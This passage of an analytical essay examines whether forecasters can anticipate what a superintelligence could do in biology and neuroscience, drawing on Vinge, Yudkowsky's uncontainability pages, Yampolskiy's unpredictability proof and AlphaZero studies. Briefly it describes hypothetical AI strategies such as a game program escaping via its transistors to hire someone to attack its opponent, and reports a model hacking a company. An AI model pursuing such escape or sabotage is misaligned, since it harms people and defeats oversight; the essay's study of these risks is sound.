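# Unknown unknowns in forecasting what a superintelligence could do in biology and neuroscience

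## The problem and the terms it is stated in

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built one, and people who try to forecast what one could do usually write a list of capabilities. For a single living cell, a forecaster might write that a superintelligence could design proteins that do not occur in nature, repair faulty genes, or make the cell produce a useful material. Some writers on AI risk argue that such a list always leaves something out, and that it leaves out more in biology and neuroscience than in fields people understand well. If they are right, anyone forecasting such a system needs a way to reason about capabilities that nobody has thought of.

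Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and Nate Soares is its president. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they start from the cell, which already contains working machines. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside the cell, takes up to 200 steps a second. The ribosome assembles whatever protein a molecule called messenger RNA specifies, and some of those proteins build things that are not protein, such as bone. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a micron wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Each is an existence proof, meaning that its presence in nature shows a capability to be physically possible. A forecaster can therefore list self-copying, solar-powered micro-factories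 among the possible capabilities without guessing about physics.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat what cells do as a lower bound, a level known to be reachable, with the levels above it unknown. They argue that evolution searches badly because it builds by small changes, each of which has to be useful on its own before the next one arrives. If a useful design needs five new genes at once, and each gene is present in 10 percent of a population, all five occur together in 0.1⁵ of the organisms, or one in 100,000, which is too rare for selection to spread the design. An engineer can change five parts in an afternoon. This is a fair argument that better designs than nature's exist, but it does not describe them. Where the supplement does describe one (materials with strong chemical bonds in place of the weak forces that hold a folded protein in shape), that design becomes one more known possibility.

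### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence are broadly similar but differ in details that matter here. Nick Bostrom's short philosophical essay *Superintelligence* (2009) compares the machine with the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as quoted in the online review *Book Review*, excludes problems where human performance has little room for improvement. This exception is sensible because even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

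The book also speaks of a machine smarter than humanity collectively, which is the relevant comparison here. Listing what one might do with a cell takes a whole profession many decades, so a system could outthink the best living biologist and still miss ideas that thousands of biologists would reach between them.

An *option* is a course of action open to an agent, whether or not anyone else has thought of it. Which courses of action are open depends on what physics allows and what the agent knows and can build.

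A *known unknown* is a question one can state but not answer. Biologists can identify genes associated with particular traits, but AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) points out that they would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person will behave under a wide range of conditions. Because the question can be stated, a forecaster can estimate the probability that it will be solved by some date and later check whether it was.

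An *unknown unknown* is a possibility that a person has not thought of. Nobody can give a current example of their own, because naming it would mean they had thought of it, so the examples come from the past. A naturalist in 1850 who listed the ways to change an inherited trait could have included selective breeding, but not editing the chemical sequence in which cells store heredity, because the naturalist had no idea that such a sequence existed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, includes the structure of DNA in a list of discoveries made between 1925 and 2025, which it uses to show how much one century can add to human knowledge.

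### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He expected people to design the first one and guessed that it would use large artificial neural circuits, which his own theory of the brain would partly explain. Ultraintelligent machines would design its successors, and he declined to guess how those would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good thus placed the limit of his forecast at the point where machines take over design from people.

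Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into the same line when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that he could not write this story and neither could anyone else. Vinge recalls this in a passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote many pages on AI. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, describes other science-fiction writers meeting "an opaque wall across the future" when they extrapolated as carefully as they could.

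In the same paper, Vinge distinguishes two ways of being smarter than humans. A mind with "weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. People would eventually reach its ideas themselves, so a list would miss them only because people had not had enough time. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the kind of mind. Vinge illustrates it with a dog whose brain runs at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. If a superintelligence stands to humans as humans stand to dogs, more time would not help people add its ideas to the list. Vinge offers this as an analogy and admits that strong superhumanity is hard to describe precisely.

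Yudkowsky took up the idea in essays that date back to 2008 or earlier. *Belief in Intelligence* compares studying intelligence to studying natural selection, where one likewise cannot predict the exact form of the next organism. His 2015 Arbital pages use the term Vingean unpredictability for the inability to predict an agent's particular actions because it is smarter than the predictor. One of them, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their own minds. The pages also consider the domain in which the agent acts, which Good's question and Vinge's wall leave out. Good and Vinge locate the difficulty in the machine's mind, but on Yudkowsky's account it also depends on how large and irregular the domain is. A companion page, *Rich domain*, ranks the human brain above chess and Go and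 below the internet in this respect.

Arbital explicitly rejects the stronger view that we can know nothing about smarter minds, and the 2025 book depends on rejecting it too. There, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outcome of building a superintelligence is an "easy call", while the strategy and technologies it would use are hard calls.

### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Good and Vinge also made forecasts of *timing*. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has a few years left. For the cell, a timing forecast would give the year in which an AI system will first design an artificial cell that copies itself.

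CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported in September 2026 that superintelligence "remains hypothetical", but that AI agents already operate alone and in groups, and that a model OpenAI was testing had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Estimates of timing differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that superintelligence is one to ten years away. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively.

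A forecast of *strength* takes a capability that already has a name and estimates how far it will go. One example is estimating how fast an artificial cell could double, given that algae need less than a day. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman made this kind of forecast about data storage. He estimated that all the books in the world contain roughly one petabit (10¹⁵ bits), allowed 100 atoms for each bit, and calculated that they would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, about 0.13 millimetres. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement compares this with a present-day two-terabyte memory card, whose storage element measures 0.6 millimetres a side and holds 17.6 trillion bits, about one fifty-seventh of Feynman's total. Engineers have not reached that density yet, but they have come a long way towards it. The comparison is possible because Feynman named a quantity.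 Benchmark results, the scores of AI systems on fixed sets of tasks, allow the same kind of check.

A forecast can also miss capabilities that nobody has named. Bostrom lists technologies that a superintelligence might develop quickly, including medical nanotechnology, human enhancement, the copying of minds into software, and self-replicating space probes. The list ends with "and more". Similarly, the Forethought paper's list of dangers from new technology includes drone swarms and nanotechnology, then ends with an entry for "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". A forecaster could correctly predict the date and strength of every technology Bostrom names and still not know how much belongs under "and more".

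The argument about unknown unknowns concerns only what a superintelligence could do once it existed, so evidence that superintelligence is decades away does not count against it. For the same reason, a good record in forecasting the strength of familiar technologies gives the argument little support.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A smarter agent finds options that humans do not find.
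2. The less humans understand a domain, the more such options remain open in it.
3. Humans understand biology and the brain poorly.
4. A superintelligence could learn enough about them to use those options.

These should imply that any list of capabilities people have imagined for a superintelligence in biology and neuroscience is only a lower bound on what it could do there.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, at least where there is room to improve on human performance, but it does not establish that there will be unknown unknowns. Greater intelligence on its own produces surprises among possibilities that people can already enumerate. For example, if Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, has 20 legal moves, its opponent can list all 20 and give each a probability of 5 percent. The winning move is on that list, though the opponent cannot tell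 which one it is. Yudkowsky adds that even a novice knows the program will not interfere with the physical board.

Premise 2 has to supply it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, gives the contrasting case of a paperclip factory. People understand paperclip production well, so the essay predicts that a superintelligence running a factory would mostly reinvent familiar advice, such as buying good equipment and building near a source of energy. Under Premise 2, a cell is unlike a paperclip factory in this respect. This is plausible, but a forecaster who does not know how a system works can miss obstacles as well as options. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky himself claims only that there is "some sense in which" richer domains seem likely to make an agent harder to contain in thought.

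Whether premise 3 holds is a factual question, and the answer varies from one part of biology to another. It also changes over time, since every advance in research weakens the premise a little. Biologists know a great deal about the parts of a cell, but much less about how those parts form an organism, and less still about how they produce its behaviour.

Much of the dispute is about premise 4. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of the book's supplement, points out that research has solved deep puzzles before, sometimes quickly and sometimes over hundreds of years. That is decent evidence that cells and brains can be understood, but little evidence of how quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run physical experiments and think the delay would probably not hinder it much. They estimate that it could think at least 10,000 times faster than a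 human. But faster thinking does not make cells grow faster, so the premise depends on how much a superintelligence could learn from few experiments.

A list of imagined capabilities is a lower bound only if everything on it is possible. Self-copying micro-factories are possible, since algae are an example. Copying a mind into software has no such precedent. If it and several other entries turned out to be impossible, the true range of capabilities could be smaller than the list and still include things nobody had listed. It is safer to conclude that the true range contains items missing from the list, and that only the entries with an existence proof or a sound calculation behind them form a lower bound. The four premises don't establish how many items are missing or how important they are.

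The wider case about AI risk does not depend entirely on this argument either. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Options people have not thought of would make success more likely. But *Book Review*, whose author largely agrees with the book, argues that a superintelligence would still get what it wants even if every technology people have not considered were ruled out.

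## Predicting that a smarter agent will succeed without predicting how

Premise 1, that a smarter agent finds options humans do not find, is easiest to examine in chess, where programs have outplayed the best humans for decades and anyone can check a game afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares use the program Stockfish 17 as an example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish by making the same moves. No human plays that well, so no human can predict all of its moves. This inability is called Vingean unpredictability. Yet anyone who knows the program's record can predict that it will beat a human opponent.

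### Two predictions about one game

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. If one player leads another by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1 and an expected score of about 0.99.

Suppose a spectator tries to predict the stronger player's next 40 moves and has an even chance of guessing each one correctly. The probability of getting all 40 right is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A spectator who guessed each move correctly 90 percent of the time would still get all 40 right in only 1.5 percent of games. A spectator can therefore be 99 percent sure that the stronger player will win, even though their prediction of the moves will almost certainly be wrong.

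That confidence cannot come from the guesses about single moves, as Arbital shows with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. A person assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make in a position, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. At every turn, the person has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

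The two forecasts differ more after a surprising move. Deep Blue plays whichever move its calculations rate highest, so if it plays one that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent has probably underestimated the move and should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the most likely explanation is that it randomly drew a poor one.

Someone who knows all the rules of chess can still predict that the stronger player will win without predicting the moves. This looks contradictory because the rules fix everything that follows from a move, and a mind that could work out all the consequences would not need separate beliefs about the moves and the outcome. People cannot work them out, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the stronger player as knowing more truths about the space of possible games.

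### What the chess case takes for granted

A forecaster of superintelligence lacks some of the facts behind the prediction that Stockfish will win, including what the system's goal is. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to. Bostrom proposed in 1998 that forecasters might do something similar for superintelligence by listing the values its makers are likely to give it and expecting the world to settle into whatever state ranks highest by those values. This works only if the makers succeed in giving it those values and it has the power to act on them.

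Uncertainty about a superintelligence's goals matters less in forecasting what it *could* do, because a forecaster can assume a goal, such as building a faster-growing cell, and ask how far the superintelligence would get. Arbital adds that people can recognise skilful design without knowing what it is for. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently and that something intelligent had made them, even if they had no idea what the power was for.

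It is harder to assume that a goal is attainable in biology than in chess. A much stronger chess player can nearly always find a way to win from a roughly equal position, and thousands of recorded games show how often this happens. A goal in biology may be impossible for any agent, and there is no record of superintelligences attempting it from which to calculate a rating. The chess analogy therefore supports the forecast that a superintelligence would get further than people wherever getting further is possible, but it provides no estimate of how much further it is possible to get with a cell or a brain.

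### Strategies that do not fit in a human mind

Vingean unpredictability means that people cannot predict which action an agent will take, while cognitive uncontainability means that they cannot hold its whole range of strategies in mind. In chess, a person can list the 20 or so legal moves in a position, but nobody can list all the plans that begin with them, so chess is containable only at the level of single moves.

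Superior intelligence is only one reason a program might surprise people. According to Arbital, a program that is less capable than humans overall could still surprise them by searching options that humans search badly. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Such anecdotes support the view that machines find options people miss, but they are weak evidence about what greater intelligence adds.

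Greater intelligence adds nothing in tic-tac-toe as long as the players can only make moves on the board. There are at most 9! (362,880) orders in which to fill the nine squares, and symmetry reduces the game to a few rules that a child can learn and that guarantee at least a draw. But in Arbital's example, a program playing tic-tac-toe might use its own transistors as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to attack the human player. Its options would then include everything it could do in the outside world, and knowing how to play tic-tac-toe would not help the human.

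In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, people also lack facts they would need to understand the agent's strategies. *Strong uncontainability*, a longer treatment of the idea, describes an agent whose strategies rely on "causal domains you can't currently model". Someone told the exact strategy would not expect it to work without learning more background facts, just as a blueprint of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to a person in the tenth century. In ordinary uncontainability, a person who is shown the plan can recognise that it would work.

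We can infer little about whether an agent is strongly uncontainable from its intelligence alone, because the answer also depends on the domain. Every agent is containable at tic-tac-toe, for example. *Strong uncontainability* gives another example from chemistry, where the rules are so well established that people can be confident no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. It contrasts this with human psychology, which is complicated, has many unknown pathways, and has produced surprises before.

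### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to turn Vingean unpredictability into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

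1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument is sound for roughly the claim that Yampolskiy defines, but that claim is narrower than it appears. To reach step 3, the person has to predict all the decisions, or at least all the difficult ones. Denying step 1 therefore shows only that the person gets some of them wrong. Other decisions may still be easy to predict, such as a superintelligence's next chess move when it has only one legal move left. The proof does not identify which decisions will be surprising, or how many.

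Step 3 also assumes that the person works unaided. Someone with a second copy of Stockfish, running on identical hardware with identical settings, could in principle predict the first copy's moves without being good at chess. One could reply that the person and the second copy together are as smart as Stockfish. The proof then holds, but its conclusion applies only to what people can work out in their own heads.

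Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions that are better than random. Even a forecaster who gives every legal chess move the same probability is well calibrated, meaning that over many positions the stated probabilities match how often things happen. That forecast contains no information beyond the rules, and a decent player could improve on it by giving more weight to sensible-looking moves. People can also predict limits on the moves, since no move takes a piece off the edge of the board. They can predict outcomes too, and Yampolskiy writes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, could predict that their systems would try to win.

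He cites a supporting result from physics. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out exactly what they will do is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some irreducible cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules, become predictable if one follows only their large-scale patterns. This does not show that a superintelligence has large-scale patterns people could follow, but exact unpredictability does not rule them out.

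Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to all programs, including unintelligent ones, and it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. It therefore gives no special support to the idea that intelligence makes agents unpredictable.

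Two of his claims go beyond the proof. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, because a wider gap produces no more surprise there. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. But safety depends on outcomes, and people might be able to bound a system's outcomes even if nobody could predict its individual actions.

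For premise 1, the proof shows that a superintelligence would sometimes act in ways no unaided person had predicted, but not that those actions were missing from the person's list of possibilities. A surprising chess move, for example, satisfies Yampolskiy's definition even though it is always on the list of legal moves.

### Futures that physics excludes

Vinge described the future beyond superhuman intelligence as unknowable, and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought serious criticism of that idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge answered them.

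One of the 13 was the physicist Michael Nielsen, whose reply Yampolskiy quotes at length. Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and called it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He granted that such predictions might be much less reliable than today's, but said people could still exclude some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics. He was responding to the common argument that forecasting is pointless because anything physics allows will become possible. Even if all of that did become possible, Nielsen argued, most of the work of finding out what physics allows would remain.

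His examples show that this work can turn up limits nobody expected, so the unknown part of the future includes limits as well as options. Special relativity (1905) gave strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 physicists found that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state, which they derived from principles known since the 1920s. A forecaster in 1981 who listed quantum copying as a possible future technology would have been wrong, because the physics known at the time already implied that it was impossible.

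Vinge had once suggested that after superhuman intelligence arrived, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and its success could be measured objectively. In his response, he conceded that some clear goals are unattainable, but he still held that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. This milder position is compatible with everything Nielsen said.

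General physical laws rule out extreme feats, such as a cell sending a signal faster than light, but hardly any biologist expects those. The laws leave open most of what a forecaster would want to know about cells and brains.

In the open email discussion that followed, Finney (1998) wrote in Nielsen's favour that although people might be like ants compared with superintelligences, ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that nothing about superintelligences is predictable. But the analogy also suggests that our predictions could miss a lot, since ants presumably cannot predict human mathematics or most human engineering.

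### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Systems that already outperform humans in a single domain can serve as evidence in arguments about superintelligence. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. If premise 1 is right, AlphaZero should have found ideas that the best human players had missed, and researchers should be able to look for them.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find concepts in AlphaZero without a person having to say what they are. AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of such lists. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line that it had considered.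 Writing *z⁺* and *z⁻* for the numbers at each step of the better and the worse line, they looked for the simplest *v* (the one with the smallest sum of absolute values) for which *v·z⁺* ≥ *v·z⁻* at every step. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases, and reversing the inequality gives a direction for something that the plan avoids.

The search began in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. It produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. The researchers kept a candidate only if it was teachable and new. They tested teachability by training an earlier version of the program on example positions and checking whether it improved on examples it had not seen. They tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced the candidate more accurately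 than patterns from human games did. The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first tried a set unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

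| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for two pieces worth six together, and had the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if Black had not advanced the pawn.

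The scores before teaching are good evidence for premise 1. People have studied chess for centuries, and world champions still missed three-quarters of these puzzles. The researchers selected ideas that were rare in human play, so that figure is not a general miss rate, but it does show that such ideas existed.

The scores after teaching provide weaker evidence about the strong form. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by training it on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster received a comparison lesson. The study also provides little evidence about any concepts that are hard to teach, because a concept reached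 the grandmasters only if another program could learn it from examples.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to see why an unfamiliar plan works. A grandmaster who doubts the queen sacrifice can play out the replies on a board and see how the attack develops. Nobody knows all the rules that determine how a cell behaves, so a biologist could not check a proposed change to one by reasoning alone.

### How familiar superhuman play looks

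The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* instead stresses how much of AlphaZero's play humans already knew. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had used for hundreds of years, and experts can usually understand its moves, at least after trying a few variations. Like human players, it controls the centre, protects its king and restricts its opponent, but it does so more consistently. The essay infers that a superintelligence's inventions may also look familiar, because the same physical laws would shape them.

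*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) supports the description of the program. It reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to think like a person. Schut and colleagues also found supporting evidence when they counted the independent directions needed to represent positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in each. In one late layer of the network, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5 percent. In another layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. On this crude measure, most of what AlphaZero represents is also present in human games.

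That modest difference accompanies a very large gap in results. The essay puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo points and a grandmaster at about 2,500, which by the formula above gives AlphaZero an expected score of 0.997. So a system can be far better than people while using mostly ideas they would recognise. Superior performance is therefore weaker evidence of unknown unknowns, though this does not cast doubt on the superior performance itself.

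The essay also argues that skill cannot make up for a bad enough starting position. It values a pawn at about 200 rating points, estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, and concludes that a grandmaster would reliably win. Some handicap must be too large for skill to overcome, but the estimate for a queen is shaky because it extrapolates from the value of one pawn, and the essay reports no games played with that handicap.

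Its other evidence is that human chess did not change much. The accuracy of play in world championship games shows no sudden jump in the 2000s or 2010s, when strong programs were already available. If the programs had found decisive ideas, one might expect human players to have copied them. But the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study learned something from AlphaZero only after researchers built special tools to extract it, so the lack of a jump may be partly because players had not learned useful ideas that the programs had found.

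Strong play looks less familiar in Go, which has far more possible positions. In the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move astonished Lee and the commentators. A comment under the essay proposes ordering tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by how many strategies they allow. The perfect player does exactly what people would do in tic-tac-toe, mostly what they would do in chess, and less often what they would do in Go. If this trend extends to rich domains such as the brain, we should expect much more unfamiliar behavior there. But three board games are weak evidence for such a trend, and people know the rules of all three completely.

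### Whether people could understand it afterwards

People might be unable to understand some ideas even after a superintelligence had used them. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether some useful domains are "conceptually closed" to humans, in which case we would look at a superintelligence's methods the way a chimpanzee looks at a household appliance.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that a human can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines.

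*Strong uncontainability* anticipates part of this argument and sets it aside as trivial. With enough paper, a person could follow rules that simulate another mind understanding something, but a clerk who carries out every step of a program that proves a theorem need not understand the theorem. Deutsch's argument therefore needs more than the universality of computation. Any explanation must also break down into parts that a human can grasp and put back together. The history of science gives some grounds for optimism about that but doesn't prove it.

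In the 1998 exchange, Hanson argued more modestly that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that his intuition went the other way but that he had no "killer argument" against this. He added that a view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five to ten years. He described a superhuman whose conscious part is no deeper than a person's but whose vast unconscious processing gives it extraordinarily good intuition. Such a creature might be unable to explain its best ideas even to a willing listener. AlphaZero is somewhat similar, since it gives no reasons for its moves and the grandmasters had to infer its concepts from examples.

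Even if Deutsch is right, the strong form of uncontainability survives, because it requires only that people lack the relevant facts at the time. They may be able to learn those facts but not have learned them yet. Deutsch's claim would rule out only a permanent barrier, which is much more than the argument about unknown unknowns requires.

His claim also allows for large differences in speed. If a superintelligence thought 10,000 times faster than a human, the minimum that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, it could do in one month the thinking that would take one person 833 years. Many people working together with computers would need less time, but the superintelligence might still have put an idea to use long before any human had worked through the explanation.

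A forecaster needs the idea before the agent has produced it. Deutsch himself holds that nobody can predict the content of knowledge that has yet to be created. A naturalist in 1850 could have followed an explanation of the structure of DNA, given a patient teacher and some chemistry, but without that teacher could not have listed gene editing as a future possibility.

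## How ignorance of a domain hides options

Premise 2 is that the less humans understand a domain, the more undiscovered options it contains. Systems that people built or used without fully understanding them are a better test of this than chess, because people know all the rules of chess. In some of these systems, a search turned up something nobody had considered. Engineers have seen this happen in electronic circuits and simulated robots, mostly by accident, and there is a related case in medicine.

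### What makes a domain rich

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for people to search for all of its best strategies, and if its known rules do not let people easily prove that an event is impossible or a goal is out of reach. Both conditions depend on what people know and can work out, so a domain can stop being rich as knowledge improves.

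His examples, from narrowest to richest, are tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, chess, Go, tic-tac-toe played in the real world, the human brain, the internet, and the real world. Logical tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Chess meets the first, since nobody can search every line of play, but its rules make it easy to prove that certain things never happen. A bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, and a player can never have more than nine queens (the original plus one for each pawn). Go has many more positions than chess, but its rules set similar limits.

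Proofs about a game's rules do not cover everything that can happen when people play at a physical board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real chess game that go beyond legal moves, such as bribing the opponent, swapping pieces while the opponent looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The human brain is also rich, because people cannot search all the ways of influencing one and do not understand it well enough to prove that a particular influence is impossible. The internet is richer still because it connects billions of brains and machines, and the real world is the richest because it contains everything else too. This ordering is rough and not based on measurement. For instance, it ranks real-world tic-tac-toe below the human brain, even though playing against a person involves a human brain.

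Arbital argues that nearly every real-world domain is or might be rich, because most things in the world interact with many others. It proposes assigning every superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable, meaning that it has more strategies than people can hold in mind. The exception is a superintelligence whose options are as narrow as reporting which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. Arbital stipulates the one-in-three figure rather than deriving it from data.

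A physical interaction alone does not give an AI an option, though. A pebble thrown on Earth slightly changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, but according to Arbital's draft notes, an AI presumably could not isolate any effect of the pebble it could control.

The second condition also leaves a gap in premise 2. That condition describes what people can prove, and a goal that nobody can rule out may still be impossible. For a medieval alchemist, chemistry met both conditions, yet no agent, however intelligent, could have turned lead into gold with the reagents of the time.

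### Three kinds of poor understanding

Whether ignorance hides options depends on what people don't know. If they don't know the rules that govern a system, as naturalists in 1850 didn't know the rules of heredity, they can miss whole categories of options, such as gene editing. They can also miss obstacles. Alchemists, for example, didn't know that chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold.

People may instead know the rules without having worked out what follows from them. This is true of chess and of many computer programs, even though programmers wrote every instruction. This kind of ignorance also hides options, but someone who learns of one can often check it against the rules, as a grandmaster can check a queen sacrifice.

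In a noisy or chaotic system, people may know the rules and still be unable to predict the outcome, because it depends on chance or on differences too small to measure. A physicist can explain a fair roulette wheel completely and still not know where to bet. Noise and chaos hide few options, since an agent cannot aim for an outcome it can neither predict nor steer. The exception is behaviour that looks like noise but has a regular cause nobody has identified, such as a roulette wheel with a bias the gambler doesn't know about.

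Physicists know the equations for the atoms in a cell, but nobody can solve them for a whole cell. Biologists therefore look for rules at the level of genes, proteins and tissues, but many of those rules remain unknown. Chance collisions between molecules also add noise to a cell's behavior.

### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

A search that tests designs on real hardware can use physical effects that a human designer would have left out. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an early experiment of this kind on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. The task is easy with a clock, or with components that take a known time to charge,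 but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's logic cells, and many people thought the task could not be done under these limits. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond.

He left the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies the more successful designs with random changes and discards the rest. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete circuit. The program loaded each circuit onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two pitches. It kept the best circuit unchanged for the next generation and filled the other 49 places with mutated and recombined offspring. No circuit in the first generation showed any ability at the task, but the best one in generation 5,000 switched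 cleanly between 5 and 0 volts. The roughly 250,000 tests took two to three weeks.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing cells at constant values and checking whether the circuit performed worse. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them worsened performance, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

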